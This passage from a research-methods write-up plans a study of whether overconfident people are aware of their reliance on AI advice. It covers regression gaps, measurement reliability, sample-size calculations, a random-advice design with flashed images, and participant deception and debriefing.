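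A lower gap can mean a more or less accurate report, depending on the average gap. A gap 4 points lower puts the higher scorer further from the truth if people on average report 10 points less reliance than they showed, but closer to it if they report 10 points more. When the researcher centres all the predictors on their averages, b₀ is the average gap and shows which case applies.

The gap also has the same weakness as the usual overconfidence scores, because it is a difference. With the same controls, b₁ equals the image score's coefficient for reported reliance minus its coefficient for measured reliance, so it can reflect either one. These invented figures show three ways this could turn out:

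| | Low scorers: measured, reported | Gap | High scorers: measured, reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers notice less | 50%, 45% | −5 | 50%, 30% | −20 |
| High scorers follow less advice and know it | 50%, 40% | −10 | 35%, 25% | −10 |
| Everyone gives the same report | 50%, 30% | −20 | 35%, 30% | −5 |

In the last row, everyone reported 30% reliance, so high scorers look more aware of their reliance only because they followed less advice. The researcher should therefore also run separate regressions for reported and measured reliance.

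Whether to control for trust is debatable. Peters and Scharlau found that people who trusted the pretend AI more also switched to its answers more (a correlation of 0.43). If overconfident people follow less advice because they trust AI less, holding trust constant removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Reporting the results both with and without this control would be sensible.

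A participant's habit of choosing high numbers could hide a real effect, because it raises both their image score and their reported reliance, which pushes b₁ upwards. Asking participants to rate a few neutral statements would help the researcher detect this habit and adjust for it.

### How many participants?

Suppose that general overconfidence and the awareness gap have a true correlation of 0.20. (This is a guess, since nobody has measured it.) Noise in both measures will make the observed correlation smaller. The performance estimate had a reliability of 0.54 over 15 days, and we can assume 0.70 for the gap:

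expected observed correlation = 0.20 × √(0.54 × 0.70) = 0.20 × 0.615 = 0.123

To find the sample size, the researcher first converts this correlation to a scale on which sampling error is nearly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.123) / (1 − 0.123)) = 0.124

She then chooses the usual 5% significance level, which contributes 1.96, and 80% power, which contributes 0.84. Power is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real.

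number of participants = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.124)² + 3 ≈ 520

A researcher who forgot about the noise and planned for a correlation of 0.20 would recruit only 194 people and have about a 40% chance of detecting the effect.

A study would need fewer people with a more reliable measure. Item confidence had a reliability of 0.77, and using it instead of the estimate would reduce the required sample to about 360 people, if the true correlation were the same. The recommended combined score should also be more reliable than the estimate alone.

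The assumed 0.70 for the gap may be optimistic, however. If two measures vary equally, the reliability of their difference is

(average reliability − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If people's true reliance has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 40 disagreements and 40 control questions would measure it with a reliability of about 0.84. Reported reliance comes from a single question, which may be no more reliable than the single estimate on the images, at 0.54. The average of the two reliabilities is 0.69. If reported and measured reliance correlate at 0.425, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the gap between them would have a reliability of (0.69 − 0.425) / (1 − 0.425), or about 0.46, and the study would need nearly 800 people.

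Asking about reliance several times and averaging the answers would help. Peters and Scharlau asked people five times during the task how much they were using the advice. But people who expect the question may start to monitor their reliance and so become more aware of it.

### Random advice on flashed images

A more direct design would measure reliance on flashed images themselves. What follows is an illustration, not a published method.

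After the ordinary image task, participants see 100 new images. This time an AI's suggestion appears with the two possible answers, and they answer only once. In reality, the computer picks the suggestion at random.

Let *f* be the fraction of images on which a person would choose whichever label the AI suggested. She always agrees with the AI on these. On the rest, the suggestion makes no difference to her answer, and because it is random, it matches her answer half of the time. The fraction of images on which she agrees with the AI, *A*, is therefore

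A = f + (1 − f) / 2

and rearranging gives

f = 2A − 1

If she agrees with the AI on 80% of the images, she followed it on 60%. If she says she followed it on 40%, her awareness gap is −20 points.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. She agreed with the AI on 80% of the images and followed it on 60%, but the AI changed only 30% of her answers, because she would have given the same answer anyway on half of the images where she followed it. If the researcher asks how often the AI *changed* her answer and compares her reply with 60%, she will seem badly unaware even if she correctly says 30%.

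The formula assumes that each suggestion is random and unrelated to what the person would have answered, which the researcher can guarantee. It also assumes that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the AI suggests. If someone does, 2A − 1 gives the fraction of images on which she followed the AI minus the fraction on which she did the opposite.

The method needs many images. With only ten, a person who ignores the AI has a 5.5% chance of agreeing with it on eight or more, and would then appear to follow it on at least 60% of the images. Even with 100 images and 80% agreement, the margin of error for *f* is about ±16 points.

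The closest published precedent is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and people had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and people could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

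In the first of two experiments, 135 students reversed their answers in 58.3% of disagreements with the robot and 1.2% of agreements. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67.3% and 2.2%. The students' final answers matched the robot's on about 79% of trials, which gives an *f* of about 57%. This matches the difference between their two reversal rates, so the formula gives the right result for the students without using their first answers. Holbrook and colleagues asked people afterwards how intelligent the robot seemed, but not how often it had changed their minds, so their data can't show an awareness gap.

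Following random advice on the flashed images isn't necessarily foolish. Someone who saw nothing would be guessing anyway, so following the advice doesn't lower her accuracy. Someone who would get 59% right alone, and who follows the AI on 60% of images regardless of what she saw, still gets about 54% right. A high *f* therefore shows that the advice influenced people, but it isn't evidence of poor judgment.

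Using flashed images for both tasks also has a drawback. If the images look clear on someone's screen, she may give a high estimate on the first task and ignore the AI on the second, and neither would be evidence that she overrates herself in general. The questions about cities avoid this problem.

#### Deception

Both designs require some deception, because few people would follow advice they knew was random. The researcher can limit the deception by truthfully telling participants that the suggestions are often wrong. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, people followed a robot's advice even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

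Some participants may realise they are being deceived. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* describes a card game in which several people who received randomised suggestions said the suggestions seemed arbitrary. Of 100 flashed images, people would probably recognise about 18, and the AI would contradict them on about nine of those. The researcher should ask participants about any suspicions before revealing the deception, and report the results with and without those who had them. Excluding suspicious participants could bias the study, since people who are sure of what they saw are probably the most likely to become suspicious.

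At the end, researchers need to tell participants that the advice was random, that no AI had judged the questions, and why the study required this. They should also let participants withdraw their data, as Rahman and colleagues did after telling people that the AI's ranking of the stocks had been fixed in advance.

### How this differs from real AI help with noisy images

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) gave people real AI help with images that were hard to make out. The 132 participants sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They had an AI's help on 192 of the photographs and worked alone on the other 64. The AI's answer appeared next to the photograph, with darker green showing higher confidence, and participants learned the correct answer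 after every trial.

Each person worked with one of three image classifiers: one worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better. All three improved people's accuracy. People with the weakest classifier were more accurate than both the classifier and people working alone, so they can't simply have been copying it. With the other two, people's accuracy was close to the classifier's, so the evidence against copying is weaker. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that people used the advice almost as well as possible.

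These results don't predict what would happen with random advice. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues attribute people's success to their familiarity with everyday objects, to the feedback they received, and to the reflection prompted by rating their confidence. People seeing flashed static-like patterns have little experience to draw on, and the researcher can't give them feedback without revealing that the AI is useless.

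The formula for *f* would also fail if the advice came from a real classifier, since people and a good AI often agree simply because both are right. On two-choice questions, if each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of questions without any influence, and the formula would wrongly give an *f* of 36%. Random advice is therefore better for measuring how much advice sways people, though Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment is a better model for studying whether they use it *well*.

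### What the possible results would mean

Suppose people with higher image scores have more negative gaps, and the separate regressions show that this comes from lower reports of reliance. The researcher could then conclude that people who rate themselves highly on the images also tend to understate the AI's influence on this task. She couldn't conclude that overconfidence *causes* them to miss that influence, since another trait, such as dogmatism, might lead to both.

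A researcher could not use the image task to pick out people who are unaware of their reliance on AI advice. At an observed correlation of 0.12, about 54% of the people with above-average image scores would have below-average gaps, compared with 50% by chance.

The image score might instead predict measured reliance but not the gap, as in the second row of the table. High scorers would then follow less advice and report following less. This would support the idea that overconfident people resist advice, but not that they are less aware of its influence. It also wouldn't show that they resist too much, because ignoring random advice does no harm. To test that, the researcher would need a condition in which the AI is usually right.

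If the score predicts neither, the sample size determines how much the result means. With 150 people, the study would have about a 32% chance of detecting the true correlation of 0.20. With 278, the number in Wang and colleagues' experiment on product ratings, the chance would still be only about 54%.

The margin of error shows the same problem. If 150 people show an observed correlation of zero, the margin is ±0.16, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26 after allowing for noise. With 520 people, the range narrows to about −0.14 to 0.14, which excludes a true correlation of 0.20. Before collecting data, the researcher should decide how small a correlation would be too small to matter, and then test whether the result falls within that limit. Rahman and colleagues ran such tests on their null results, but only as an exploratory analysis after the fact.

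Even a convincing null result wouldn't show that people are aware of their reliance. Everyone might underestimate the AI's influence by about 20 points, whatever their image score. The score then wouldn't predict the size of the gap, and the important result would be the average gap, b₀.
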